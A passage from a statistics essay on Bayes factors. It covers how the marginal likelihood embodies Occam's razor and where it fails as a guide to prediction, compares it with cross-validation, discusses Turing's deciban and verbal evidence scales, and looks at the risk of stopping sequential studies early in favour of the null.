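MacKay, like Jefferys and Berger, argued that the razor needs no prior preference for simplicity. The large odds for "add n" and for relativity came entirely from the marginal likelihoods.

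Critics, including the philosopher Kevin Kelly, reply that starting with even odds between two models can hide a strong preference among the possibilities inside them. Suppose a coin's chance of heads can only be 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and someone with no preference among these eleven possibilities gives each a probability of 1/11. After 55 heads in 100 tosses, the probability that the coin is fair is almost exactly 1/2, because a 60% chance of heads explains the tosses nearly as well and the other nine possibilities explain them far worse.

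The ten unfair coins can also be treated as a single flexible model that gives them equal weight. The Bayes factor is then 9.9 to 1 in favour of the fair coin, so someone who starts with even odds between the two models ends up fairly confident that the coin is fair. Those even odds give the fair coin a prior probability of 1/2 and each unfair coin 1/20. The fair coin therefore starts out ten times as probable as any rival, and this difference in prior probability explains the whole difference between the two conclusions.

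So even odds are an assumption, but so is equal weight on every value. In the apple tree example, giving every possible number equal weight made a general law almost impossible to confirm. Scientists often have reasons to single out an exact value, as Haldane did for the primrose genes. There are also good reasons to single out "fair" for a coin from ordinary change, or "no effect" for a claim of telepathy. Where no such reason exists, a Bayes factor of 9.9 to 1 still correctly measures how strongly the data favour one theory over the other, but there is little reason to start from even odds.

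Karl Popper objected in 1959 that a simpler theory is often less probable than a complex one. A fair coin is one case of a coin with some fixed chance of heads, so "the coin is fair" can't be more probable than "the coin has some fixed chance of heads". This is true but doesn't affect the test, because the flexible model spreads its probability smoothly over all values and so gives probability zero to exactly one half. The test therefore compares "exactly one half" with "some other value", neither of which includes the other.

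A harder problem for the razor is that a theory can be as constrained as possible and still be absurd. After a hundred coin tosses, anyone can propose that the coin was bound to produce exactly the sequence it did. This theory has no free parameters and a marginal likelihood of 1, so the Bayes factor favours it over the fair coin by about 10³⁰ to 1. Only the prior odds can rule it out. Before the tosses there were 2¹⁰⁰ such theories, one for each sequence, and if they share their prior probability equally, together they make the same predictions as a fair coin.

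The blog post *Bayesianism doesn't justify Occam Razor* (2006) argues that the penalty also depends on which parameters we average over and which we compare. Suppose we describe a scatter of points as a mixture of bell curves and don't know how many curves to use. If we average over the curves' positions and widths separately for each number of curves, the marginal likelihood usually favours a small number. If we instead search for the single best combination of number, positions and widths, we get one curve per point. Separating the number of curves from their positions and widths is natural here, but when a model's parameters have no clear meaning, someone has to choose how to group them.

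### Few parts or narrow predictions

Dubova, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025), in *Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?*, distinguish two senses of "simple". Parsimony by components means having few causes, variables or mechanisms, and parsimony by constraints means allowing few patterns in the data. The two often go together, but a theory can have one without the other. Quantum electrodynamics, the theory of how light and matter interact, has many theoretical components but makes extremely precise predictions.

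The marginal likelihood penalises models that only loosely constrain the data, and doesn't directly penalise them for having more components. Murray and Ghahramani, for example, found that their model with no parameters spread its probability most widely across possible data sets. So the razor doesn't generally support the everyday rule that an explanation with fewer causes is better.

Constraints help only if they are right. Dubova and colleagues suggest that "no effect" is a sensible starting point for an untested drug if most new drugs do nothing. For aspirin, known to act on many parts of the body, it may be more reasonable to expect several side effects. They conclude that parsimony is one tool among several and not a universal guide to scientific progress. One of the co-authors, Wagenmakers, has done much to promote Bayes factors in psychology.

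Rasmussen and Ghahramani (2001) showed in *Occam's Razor* how a very large model can avoid the penalty. They used a sum of waves to model 24 noisy measurements of a function that jumps from −1 to 1. A model of order D has 2D + 1 weights, one for a constant and one for each sine and cosine wave of frequencies 1 to D. No finite number of waves can produce the jump exactly.

They first gave every weight a prior of the same width and compared orders 0 to 11. The most probable order was about 6, and both smaller and larger models did worse, as we would expect from MacKay's figure. Then they made the prior variance of each weight proportional to 1/d³, where d is the wave's frequency, which favoured small amplitudes for fast waves. Now, once the model was complex enough, adding more waves changed neither the marginal likelihood nor the predictions. The extra weights had such narrow priors that they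 barely affected the predictions, like the cubic term in Fowlie's law for a falling object.

The large models also gave more sensible predictions. Under the first prior, the favoured order-6 model confidently predicted a dip in the gap between two clusters of measurements, where the true function has none.

Rasmussen and Ghahramani then fixed the order at 200, which gives 401 weights for 24 measurements, and varied the power of d in the prior. Low powers favour jagged functions, and high powers favour smooth ones. The marginal likelihood was highest at a power of about 3. The penalty still applied, but to the jaggedness of the functions rather than the number of weights.

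### Gelman and MacKay on large models

Andrew Gelman and MacKay discussed the same issue in 2011. Gelman disliked MacKay's treatment of Occam factors and quoted the statistician Radford Neal, who advised against deliberately limiting a model's complexity when the problem is evidently complex. Neal said that if a simple model beats a complex one, we should find out why and build a better complex model.

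MacKay agreed. He wanted people to use models as large as they believed in, and thought it dangerous to favour simpler ones for arbitrary reasons. He argued that the razor appears anyway when people do the calculation honestly. He gave the example of a function with infinitely many parameters and one further parameter that controls how wiggly it is. The wiggliest functions fit the data best, but the posterior distribution peaks at a moderate wiggliness. Rasmussen and Ghahramani's experiment with 401 weights shows the same pattern.

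Gelman accepted that example, but he objected to using Bayesian calculations to conclude, say, that a coefficient has a 60% probability of being exactly zero. He would keep the coefficient and shrink its estimate towards zero.

Gelman's approach avoids the initial fall for the weak effect because it estimates the effect's size instead of testing whether it is zero. Suppose 100 measurements average 0.1. With a normal prior with τ = 1, the estimate is 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.10. If 1,000 measurements also average 0.1, the estimate is still 0.10, but the standard deviation falls to 0.03. Neither estimate is misleading, whereas the Bayes factor favours the null model by 6 to 1 in the smaller sample.

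Shrinking an estimate towards zero seems the better approach when nobody believes that the effect is exactly zero, as with most social policies. It can't replace the test when an exact value is a serious possibility. For example, we can't use it to find out whether two genes are on different chromosomes, or whether telepathy exists.

MacKay also suggested replacing "simpler" with "briefer". An efficient code gives an outcome of probability P a message of length log(1/P), so the most probable explanation has the shortest message. But this makes the razor almost true by definition, and the length of the message depends on the probabilities we used to build the code.

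Fortuin (2026) generalises this point in *Occam's Razor in Bayesian Inference* by comparing Bayesian model comparison with data compression and PAC-Bayes theory, which gives guarantees about errors on new data. Simplicity depends on a prior in the Bayesian approach, on a code in compression, and on a reference distribution in PAC-Bayes. Even the length of the shortest computer program that produces the data can differ between computers by up to a constant, and no algorithm can calculate it in general. Fortuin concludes that no measure of complexity works across different classes of models, such as neural networks and symbolic programs.

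We can still compare such models, because each gives a probability to the same data. The comparison shows which model, with its prior, predicted the data better. Calling that model "simpler" adds nothing unless we have an independent definition of simplicity.

### Forecasts made before learning

The claim about prediction has a different weakness, because the marginal likelihood scores a model's forecasts as the data arrive, including those made from almost no data. These early forecasts may reveal very little about how well the model will predict once it has been fitted to all the data.

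Suppose 100 of the normal measurements average 0.1, and compare two flexible models, one with τ = 1 and one with τ = 100. Their forecasts for the next measurement are practically the same, 0.099 and 0.100. Yet the marginal likelihood is about a hundred times higher for the model with τ = 1, because the other model made much worse early forecasts.

Machine learning researchers have disagreed about this. Immer, Bauer and colleagues (2021) used an approximate marginal likelihood to choose the design of neural networks, which is attractive when there are no spare data for testing. Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization*, replied that the marginal likelihood is good for testing fixed hypotheses, such as relativity against its rivals, but not for choosing the trained model that will predict best.

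Their clearest counterexample is a sum of waves like Rasmussen and Ghahramani's. The true curve had waves up to frequency 9, and the weights tended to shrink as 1/d² at frequency d. Lotfi and colleagues measured the curve at 100 points, with noise of standard deviation 0.1, and compared models of order 3 and order 9. Both models gave every weight a prior with standard deviation 1. The log marginal likelihood was 53.8 for order 3 and 28.9 for order 9, which is about 65 billion to 1 in favour of the model that could not produce the true curve. But the order 9 model fitted the true curve much better.

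The order 9 model forecast worse than the order 3 model at first and better after about 50 points, but its total score stayed behind until 297. From about 50 to 297 points, the marginal likelihood was therefore higher for the worse predictor. The same catch-up phenomenon appeared with the two novels, where the models had far more parameters. A better prior solved the problem, as it did in Murray's smoothed model of *Alice*. When Lotfi and colleagues gave the order 9 model priors that shrank as 1/d², it forecast about as well as order 3 in small samples and as well as the original order 9 model in large ones.

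The marginal likelihood can also reward overfitting if researchers adjust the prior to the data. In another example, Lotfi and colleagues used a small neural network to set a model's prior mean, which is the average curve it predicts before it is given any data. They tuned the network to maximise the marginal likelihood. The model fitted the 50 training points but made confident, wrong predictions beyond them. Tuning the prior in this way is a mild version of seeing a sequence of coin tosses and then proposing that the coin was bound to produce it.

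### Neural networks

Lotfi and colleagues also tested 25 image-recognition networks of different depths and widths on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard sets of small labelled images. They ranked the networks by marginal likelihood and by accuracy on new images. When the prior kept the weights small (a precision, or inverse variance, of 100), the two rankings agreed to some extent. With wider priors (precisions of 0.1 and 0.001), the correlation became increasingly negative, so networks with higher marginal likelihoods tended to be less accurate. Yet widening the prior hardly changed the networks' accuracy.

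Tuning the width of the prior by maximising the marginal likelihood restored a positive correlation when each layer of the network had its own prior width. With a single width for the whole network, the correlation was still negative among the plain convolutional networks, which process an image through a series of local filters.

Lotfi and colleagues also trained six networks, with between 62,006 and 20 million parameters, on 250 to 45,000 images. The marginal likelihood correlated positively with performance on new images when the training set was small and negatively when it was large.

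These results are weaker evidence than the wave example, because nobody can calculate the exact marginal likelihood of such networks. Lotfi and colleagues approximated it with Laplace's method, which they show penalises parameters heavily and can be wrong when many different settings fit equally well. In one test case, the Laplace estimate kept falling as the prior widened, while the true marginal likelihood stayed roughly constant. Some of the bad rankings may therefore come from the approximation, but they point out that most of their other experiments used exact calculations and showed the same kind of failure.

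### Dropping the first forecasts

Lotfi and colleagues propose the conditional marginal likelihood as a partial remedy. It leaves out the first forecasts and multiplies the rest. Since the result depends on the order of the data, they average its logarithm over several random orders. For neural networks, they used a version that needs less computation, in which they trained on 80% of the data, used 5% to adjust the width of the approximate posterior, and scored the forecasts for the remaining 15%.

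This score correlated positively with accuracy for both narrow and wide priors, except in the largest convolutional networks, which were overconfident. For the waves, Lotfi and colleagues report conditional scores of 28.9 for order 9 and 11.45 for order 3, based on the last 15 or so points. The 28.9 is almost certainly a misprint, because it repeats the full score for order 9, and with this much noise even forecasts that hit all 16 points exactly could not score above about 22. A model that knew the true curve would typically score about 14, so order 9's real lead is probably nearer 3 than 17.

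The method did best when Lotfi and colleagues used it to tune models that combine a neural network with a Gaussian process, a flexible prior over functions. In estimating the angle of a person's head, the average squared error fell from 0.12 to 0.066 for one version and from 0.10 to 0.076 for another. But the stated uncertainties on the lower errors, 0.08 and 0.05, are larger than the reductions.

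For the weak effect, dropping the first forecasts removes much of the initial fall, but it has a drawback. The table shows the average evidence from 1,000 measurements with τ = 1 for different numbers of dropped forecasts.

| Forecasts dropped | Odds for the effect if it is 0.1 | Odds for the null if there is no effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.7 | 19 |
| 10 | 15 | 9 |
| 100 | 29 | 3.1 |
| 500 | 8.6 | 1.4 |
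| 850 | 2.0 | 1.1 |

Dropping the first 100 forecasts, where the null model does better, is the best choice for detecting this effect. But when the null model is true, the early forecasts also supply most of the evidence for it. If we always drop the first half of the forecasts, the average odds for a true null never exceed about 1.4 to 1, however much data we collect.

### Criticisms of the conditional score

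Kirsch (2023), in *Bayesian Model Selection*, argues that dropping forecasts may not help. A model can predict badly because its prior puts too much weight on the wrong parameter values, which matters less as data accumulate, or because no parameter value describes the data correctly, which more data can't fix. If the model with the better prior has the worse structure, it will predict better at first and worse later. A score that adds up forecasts over any stretch of data can then pick the model that will predict worse. Kirsch shows this for the conditional marginal likelihood in a simple task with yes-or-no outcomes. In the table above, dropping only 10 forecasts causes a milder form of this problem, since it keeps 90 in which the null model does better.

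Kirsch also points out that scoring several new observations together differs from scoring them one at a time. Lotfi and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model that has two equally plausible parameter settings. One gives two observations probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, and the other gives them 0.9 and 0.1. Averaged over the settings, each observation has probability 0.5, so scoring them separately gives 0.25, but the probability of both together is 0.09 under either setting. For a user who wants each prediction to be good on its own, 0.25 is the relevant score, but the conditional marginal likelihood uses 0.09.

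Defenders of the ordinary marginal likelihood rely on PAC-Bayes theory. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) cites a 2016 theorem that turns a high marginal likelihood into a guarantee of good predictions on new data, under certain conditions on the errors. Lotfi and colleagues accept the theorem but give reasons why it offers little comfort:

- It limits the average error of a single parameter setting drawn at random from the posterior, while Bayesian predictions average over all the settings.
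- It holds only for a model fixed before anyone looks at the data. Comparing k models adds ln k to the penalty in the guarantee, and tuning a prior continuously removes the guarantee altogether.
- A low marginal likelihood gives a weak guarantee, but the model may still predict well, as the order 9 waves did.

The *Primer* describes the debate as "far from concluded" and says the marginal likelihood's good practical record justifies more research. Fortuin's 2026 review doesn't settle it either. He notes that recent guarantees for deep networks depend on how far a trained network can be compressed, which is closer to data compression than to the marginal likelihood. So a higher marginal likelihood can be a useful guide to prediction when the priors are sensible and there are few candidate models, but it doesn't ensure better predictions.

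### Cross-validation on a weak effect

People who care mainly about prediction often use cross-validation. In the leave-one-out version, they remove one observation, fit each model to the rest, score its forecast of the missing observation, and repeat this for every observation.

Fong and Holmes, in *On the marginal likelihood and cross-validation*, proved that the marginal likelihood is equivalent to a form of cross-validation that leaves out every possible number of observations, in every possible way, and averages the log scores. This includes leaving out all the data, in which case the forecast comes from the prior alone. Leave-one-out cross-validation scores only forecasts that use all the other observations, so it hardly depends on the prior in large samples.

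For the normal measurements, we can work out what this does to a weak effect. Suppose the flexible model forecasts each measurement by the average of the others, and the null model forecasts zero. The flexible model's lead in total log score is then approximately

z²/2 − 1,

which is the same as AIC's score. The log Bayes factor has nearly the same first term but subtracts the growing Occam penalty instead of 1.

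On average, the lead starts at about −½ and rises steadily, so the initial fall disappears. Like AIC, cross-validation on average starts to favour an effect of 0.1 at about 100 measurements. Before that point it tends to favour the null model, which does predict better on average with so few measurements.

The table shows how often each method prefers the flexible model, however slightly, with τ = 1 for the Bayes factor.

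| Measurements | Cross-validation, effect of 0.1 | Bayes factor, effect of 0.1 | Cross-validation, no effect | Bayes factor, no effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98 | 34% | 12% | 16% | 3% |
| 530 | 81% | 42% | 16% | 1.2% |
| 1,060 | 97% | 73% | 16% | 0.8% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 100% | 16% | 0.2% |

Cross-validation detects the weak effect with far fewer measurements, but like AIC, it gives false alarms at a steady rate when there is no effect. It also can't provide strong evidence for a true null model. If the measurements average exactly zero, the null model's lead is only about 1 on the log scale, or 2.7 to 1, whether there are a hundred measurements or a million, because the two models' forecasts are nearly identical.

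Quentin Gronau and Eric-Jan Wagenmakers criticised Bayesian leave-one-out cross-validation because it didn't favour a true simpler model strongly enough. *Comments on Limitations of Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation for Model Selection*, a reply, calls this a known limitation that arises when people use the method in a way that isn't recommended. Both positions are consistent with the formula, because cross-validation can't show that an effect is zero, but people who only want good forecasts don't need it to.

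Forecasting accuracy can also be a poor guide to whether an effect matters. The Facebook message raised turnout by about a hundredth of a standard deviation. Accounting for the message would reduce the squared error in predicting whether one person votes by at most 0.01%, an improvement few cross-validation studies could detect. Among a million people, the message would add about 3,900 voters.

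## How should a Bayes factor be read as a degree of support?

With an effect of 0.1 and τ = 1, the average evidence at 98 measurements is 3.7 to 1 against the effect. Statisticians have proposed a unit for measuring evidence and a set of verbal labels to help researchers judge how strong such evidence is.

### Turing's unit

Bayes factors can be measured in bans, a unit that comes from wartime codebreaking. Good (1979), in *A. M. Turing's Statistical Work in World War II*, recalls that he was Turing's main statistical assistant in 1941, when their team scored hypotheses by adding logarithms of Bayes factors. They wrote the scores on sheets printed in Banbury, which led Turing to name the unit the ban. One ban is a factor of 10, and a deciban, a tenth of a ban, is a factor of about 1.26. Good thought that a deciban or half a deciban was about the smallest change in evidence that people can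 notice intuitively.

In a later survey, Good, in *Weight of Evidence*, explains why the logarithm of the Bayes factor is the right quantity. He assumes that the weight of some evidence can depend only on how probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true and how probable it is if the hypothesis is false. He also assumes that a person's final probability depends only on the initial probability and this weight. It follows that the weight must increase with the ratio of the two probabilities, which is the Bayes factor. If we also want weights to add up as they do on a pair of scales, we have to take the logarithm. The rule for changing one's mind is then a sum:

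initial log odds + weight of evidence = final log odds.

For example, someone who starts with odds of 100 to 1 on the null model has 20 decibans in its favour. A Bayes factor of 10 for an effect takes away 10 decibans, which leaves odds of 10 to 1 on the null.

Good also shows why we can't measure support by how far a probability rises. Raising a probability from 1/2 to 3/4 takes a Bayes factor of 3, but raising it by the same amount from 3/4 to 1 takes an infinite one.

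One of his examples is a die that is either fair or loaded to land on six a third of the time. Each six doubles the odds that the die is loaded, adding 3 decibans. Any other number multiplies the odds by 4/5, subtracting 1 deciban. On average, a loaded die gains about a third of a deciban per roll and a fair one loses about as much, so it takes roughly 60 rolls to reach 20 decibans in either direction. There is no initial fall, because neither hypothesis has an unknown parameter.

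A weak effect gives far less evidence per observation. If we compare an effect of exactly 0.1 with no effect, and the effect is real, each measurement adds about 0.02 decibans on average, so it takes about 46 measurements to add one deciban.

Turing also worked out that if the weight of evidence for a true hypothesis follows a bell curve, its standard deviation in decibans is about three times the square root of its average. A study that should give 20 decibans on average therefore has a standard deviation of about 13, and roughly one such study in fifteen will favour the false hypothesis. Good calls this spread "disconcertingly large" in radar work and says the same was true of the codebreaking.

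### Verbal labels

Jeffreys suggested dividing the scale into steps of half a ban, or 5 decibans, and gave each step a description. Kass and Raftery merged two of his steps, then proposed their own cut-offs. They took the natural logarithm of the Bayes factor and doubled it, which makes the result comparable to a common test statistic. A third version, which Statlect's *Jeffreys scale* reproduces, has become common in psychology.

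| Bayes factor | Jeffreys (two steps merged) | Kass and Raftery | Later version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | not worth more than a bare mention | not worth more than a bare mention | anecdotal |
| 3.7 | substantial | positive | moderate |
| 15 | strong | positive | strong |
| 35 | strong | strong | very strong |
| 120 | decisive | strong | extreme |

The labels are useful shorthand, but Kass and Raftery say that Jeffreys's categories are "not a calibration of the Bayes factor". They describe the categories as rough statements about standards of evidence in science, and the standard can change with the subject. For example, they cite the forensic scientist Ian Evett, who argued that forensic evidence alone should be enough to convict someone only if it brings the odds of guilt to at least 1,000 to 1.

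Reducing a Bayes factor to a label loses information. Bayes factors of 2.9 and 3.1 get different labels, although they differ by only 0.3 decibans, which is too little to notice. Factors of 3.3 and 9.9 share a label but differ by nearly 5 decibans. Labels also can't be combined, whereas six independent Bayes factors of 2.5, each labelled "anecdotal", multiply to 244 when they all concern exact hypotheses such as the loaded die.

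The label also leaves out the rival model. On the later version of the scale, the Bayes factor of 35 to 1 for no effect in the Facebook experiment counts as very strong evidence, although the rival model predicted large effects.

### From Bayes factors to probabilities

How strongly a reader should believe a model also depends on the prior odds, which a verbal label doesn't include. The next table gives the posterior probability of the null model for three different prior odds.

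| Bayes factor | Null starts at 20% | Null starts at 50% | Null starts at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 to 1 for the null | 96% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 10 to 1 for the null | 71% | 91% | 99% |
| 3.7 to 1 for the null | 48% | 79% | 97% |
| 10 to 1 for the effect | 2.4% | 9% | 47% |
| 100 to 1 for the effect | 0.2% | 1% | 8% |

A Bayes factor of 10 to 1 for an effect counts as strong on Jeffreys's scale. But someone who began 90% sure that there was no effect, perhaps because the claim was about telepathy, should now find the two models about equally probable. If the Bayes factor is 3.7 to 1 for the null, someone who began about 80% sure of an effect should now be undecided, and someone who thought the two models equally probable should still give the effect a probability of about one in five.

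### Do people weigh evidence this way?

Good hoped that doctors, lawyers and jurors would learn to judge in decibans. Psychologists have begun to test whether people allow for flexibility at all. Piasini, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested 202 people in four groups for *How Occam's razor guides human decision-making*. Each trial showed two shapes and ten red dots scattered around a hidden point on one of them, and people had to say which shape the point was on. In one version, the shapes were a single spot and a line. A line can explain dots in more places, so an ideal Bayesian should choose the spot when the dots lie halfway between them. The researchers scored people's aversion to flexible shapes so that 1 was ideal and 0 meant choosing purely by closeness. The average was 4.7 for the number of dimensions, 2.2 for the way a shape curves, 1.1 for dots near the end of a shape and 0.2 for its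 length or size. Another 201 people only had to say which shape was closer to the centre of the dots. Any such aversion is a mistake in that task, yet their scores followed much the same pattern. People in these experiments therefore penalised flexibility without being told to, but not by the right amounts. *Humans neglect complexity in predictive model selection* found the opposite. Its participants saw competing predictive models along with the data used to fit them, and they often preferred models that overfitted. The two results may be compatible because the tasks differ, but together they give little reason to trust intuition about how large the penalty should be.

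### What 3.7 to 1 means at 98 measurements

Suppose a sample of 98 measurements gives a Bayes factor of 3.7 to 1 for the null, with τ = 1. By the formula, the measurements must average 0.14 in one direction or the other, which is 1.4 standard errors from zero. If the average is +0.14, it is larger than the 0.1 that we have been treating as the true effect, yet the Bayes factor favours no effect.

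The result means the data were more probable under a model predicting an effect of exactly zero than under one predicting effects of around 1. It does not mean the effect is zero. The same 98 measurements favour an effect of exactly 0.1 over no effect by 2.5 to 1. Both ratios are correct, and they differ because they compare zero with different alternatives.

It also doesn't mean that the next hundred measurements will point the same way. Given the first 98, the next hundred will favour the flexible model if they average more than about 0.09. If the true effect is 0.1, this happens 54% of the time, so a researcher who found evidence against this real effect has about an even chance of seeing the next batch point the other way. If there is no effect, it happens 18% of the time.

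An interval for the effect is much clearer. Under the flexible model, the effect has a 95% probability of lying between −0.06 and 0.34, so the study has ruled out the large effects the prior allowed for, but not a small one.

### Evidence and strength

Marrelec and Giron similarly note that their measure of dependence can have the same value for a large amount of data on two weakly dependent signals as for a small amount of data on two strongly dependent ones. The next table shows this for the normal measurements, with τ = 1 and a Bayes factor of exactly 10 to 1 for an effect in every row.

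| Measurements | Average that gives 10 to 1 | 95% interval for the effect |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.63 | 0.18 to 1.03 |
| 200 | 0.22 | 0.08 to 0.36 |
| 2,000 | 0.078 | 0.034 to 0.122 |
| 20,000 | 0.027 | 0.013 to 0.041 |

All four results get the same label for strength of evidence, but a doctor would care a great deal whether a treatment's effect was 0.63 or 0.027. A Bayes factor measures how well the data separate two models, so a reader given only the Bayes factor can't tell how large or important the effect is.

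Dividing the log Bayes factor by the number of observations would bring it closer to a measure of strength. Marrelec and Giron consider this kind of measure but reject it for their purpose because it settles at a fixed value and no longer reflects how sure we should be that there is any dependence. They say that changes in their own measure are unambiguous for a given pair of systems, since more data or less noise moves it towards the correct end of its scale. During the initial fall, however, it moves towards the wrong end.

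It is therefore safer to report the Bayes factor, with the prior used to compute it, separately from an interval for the effect size.

Psychologists have argued about whether testing or estimation matters more. In 2019 Jorge Tendeiro and Henk Kiers reviewed eleven issues with Bayesian tests of null hypotheses. Several were misreadings, such as mistaking a Bayes factor for the posterior odds, or thinking that a high one means a model is probably correct, when it shows only that the model did better than its rival. Others were properties of the method, such as its dependence on the prior and its tendency to disagree with interval estimates. They recommended looking at the whole posterior distribution of the effect, which they thought gave a more complete picture. Don van Ravenzwaaij and Eric-Jan Wagenmakers replied that many of the recommendations were good, but that the review was too pessimistic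 and several of the supposed issues were advantages. They argued that testing and estimation do different jobs.

For the sample of 98 measurements, the interval from −0.06 to 0.34 shows that a small effect is still possible, which is not clear from the Bayes factor of 3.7 to 1 alone. But the interval is calculated on the assumption that there is some effect, so it can never count in favour of zero. Readers need the Bayes factor to judge whether an effect exists, and they also need the interval if they have to decide what to do next.

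### Stopping too early

Misreading a Bayes factor matters most when researchers use it to decide whether to continue a study. In a sequential design, they calculate the Bayes factor as the data come in, and stop in favour of the effect if BF10 reaches one threshold or in favour of the null if BF01 reaches another. Clinical researchers call the second case "stopping for futility".

Pawel and Held (2026), in *Bayes Factor Group Sequential Designs*, begin with a simulated study in which the effect is real. After about 20 observations, the evidence for the null passes 3 to 1, and a researcher using that threshold would have stopped and reported no effect. After about 50 observations, the evidence shifts towards the effect and soon passes 10 to 1 in its favour.

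The chance of such a mistake is hard to calculate because the results at successive checks depend on each other, so researchers have usually estimated it by simulating thousands of studies. Pawel and Held observe that many Bayes factors depend on the data only through z, so a threshold for the Bayes factor is a limit on z. They can then calculate the chance from the joint distribution of z at successive checks, which is a known multivariate normal distribution. For one design, this took a few seconds, compared with about 20 minutes for simulation.

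Felix Schönbrodt and Wagenmakers published that design in 2018. It compares two groups, starting with 40 people in each and checking the Bayes factor after every further pair up to 100. It stops for the null at 6 to 1 and for the effect at 30 to 1, using the default prior restricted to positive effects. Pawel and Held find that if the true effect is around 0.5, the study stops for the effect 70.3% of the time and wrongly stops for the null 1.8% of the time, with an average of 69 people per group. If there is no effect, it correctly stops for the null 71.3% of the time and wrongly stops for the effect 0.5% of the time.

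These are excellent error rates, but they apply to an effect of about 0.5. The same normal approximation gives a rough idea of what happens when the effect is smaller:

| True effect | Chance that the study stops for the null |
|---|---|
| 0 | 71% |
| 0.1 | 47% |
| 0.2 | 24% |
| 0.3 | 10% |
| about 0.5 | 1.8% |

For an effect of 0.1, the average evidence for a real effect keeps falling until each group has more than 100 people, so it falls throughout this design. Nearly half of these studies would end by reporting a Bayes factor of at least 6 to 1 against a real effect. This is consistent with Turing's theorem, because its limit of one in six applies to effects that follow the prior, and most of those are much larger than 0.1.

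Many studies check their data only once before the end. Pawel and Held cite a review which found that clinical trials with interim analyses most often have one or two. The next table shows the effect of a single check on the normal measurements with τ = 1.

| Measurements at the check | Stops at 6 to 1, effect of 0.1 | Stops at 6 to 1, no effect | Stops at 10 to 1, effect of 0.1 | Stops at 10 to 1, no effect |
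|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 36% | 45% | 0% | 0% |
| 100 | 49% | 69% | 5% | 8% |
| 200 | 46% | 81% | 27% | 60% |
| 400 | 33% | 88% | 21% | 76% |
| 800 | 14% | 92% | 8% | 85% |

At 50 measurements the check barely distinguishes an effect of 0.1 from none, since it stops the study almost equally often in either case. The row for 50 has zeros because the data can't favour the null by 10 to 1 with fewer than 99 measurements, even if they average exactly zero. A strict threshold for the null gives some protection, because no threshold above τ/δ can be reached until after the low point. But the risk at 10 to 1 is still 27% at 200 measurements.

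### Exact alternatives and distorted estimates

Pawel and Held's two worked examples have no initial fall, because they compare the null with an effect of one exact size. The first is a trial of the drug ropeginterferon in polycythaemia vera, a disease in which the body makes too many red blood cells. The investigators planned the trial around the drug tripling the odds of keeping the blood within a safe range. The data favoured this effect over no benefit by 9.2 to 1 after 50 patients and by 27.9 to 1 after 100. With a threshold of 10 to 1, a Bayesian trial would have stopped at the second check, which is when the real trial stopped. In the designs that Pawel and Held tried for this trial, the rate of misleading results stayed below 5% however often they checked the data.

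Those rates assume that the odds ratio is either exactly 1 or exactly 3. If it were 1.5, it would be closer on the logarithmic scale to 1 (no benefit) than to 3 (the planned benefit), and adding patients would strengthen the evidence for no benefit.

The second example has the same limitation. Rats received a low, medium or high dose of a weight-loss drug, and the researchers compared no effect with a loss of 5 grams. For the low dose, the evidence for no effect passed 10 to 1 after ten rats. Pawel and Held calculate that stopping each comparison when it reached 10 to 1 would have saved 11 rats. But the low-dose result is evidence against a loss of 5 grams, and a true loss of 2 grams would also tend to produce it.

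Stopping at a threshold also distorts the estimated size of the effect. Suppose two researchers sample the same population, where the true effect is 0.1. The first checks the Bayes factor after 100 measurements and stops if it reaches 10 to 1 for the effect or 6 to 1 for the null. The second stops whenever the first does, regardless of her own data. Over many repetitions, the second researcher's measurements will average 0.1. The first researcher's measurements average 0.34 when she stops for the effect, which happens about 2% of the time, and 0.03 when she stops for the null.

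Psychologists disagree about whether to use a Bayes factor to decide when to stop collecting data. The Bayes factor correctly compares the two models whatever made the researcher stop, and if effects really follow the prior, the posterior odds are right too. But anyone who uses the estimate from a study that stopped early to plan the next one should allow for the distortion in it.

### Planning for the low point

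To avoid stopping inside the fall, researchers have to decide in advance on the smallest effect they would be sorry to miss. A single check at the low point for this effect is far too early. With τ = 1 and a threshold of 6 to 1, the chance of wrongly stopping for the null drops below 10% only at much larger samples:

| Smallest effect that matters | Low point | Earliest check with under 10% false stops | Measurements for an average of 10 to 1 for the effect |
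|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 23 | 160 | 227 |
| 0.1 | 98 | 960 | 1,060 |
| 0.05 | 398 | 4,900 | 4,840 |

For the weaker effects, the earliest safe check for the null comes at about the sample size the study would need anyway to find the effect. Stopping early for the null therefore saves almost no observations if missing a weak effect would be a serious mistake. Researchers can still stop early for the effect at any point, so they can apply a threshold for the effect from the start and one for the null only later.

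A narrower prior also reduces the risk of wrongly stopping for the null. With τ = 0.2, the evidence for the null can't reach 6 to 1 before 875 measurements. At 1,000 measurements, only about 0.2% of studies of an effect of 0.1 would wrongly stop for the null, compared with 9% when τ is 1. But if there is no effect, fewer than 30% of studies would stop for the null at that point, compared with 93%. No threshold or prior solves this problem for a researcher limited to 100 measurements. The most accurate conclusion from such a study is that it has ruled out large effects but doesn't yet provide useful evidence about small ones.
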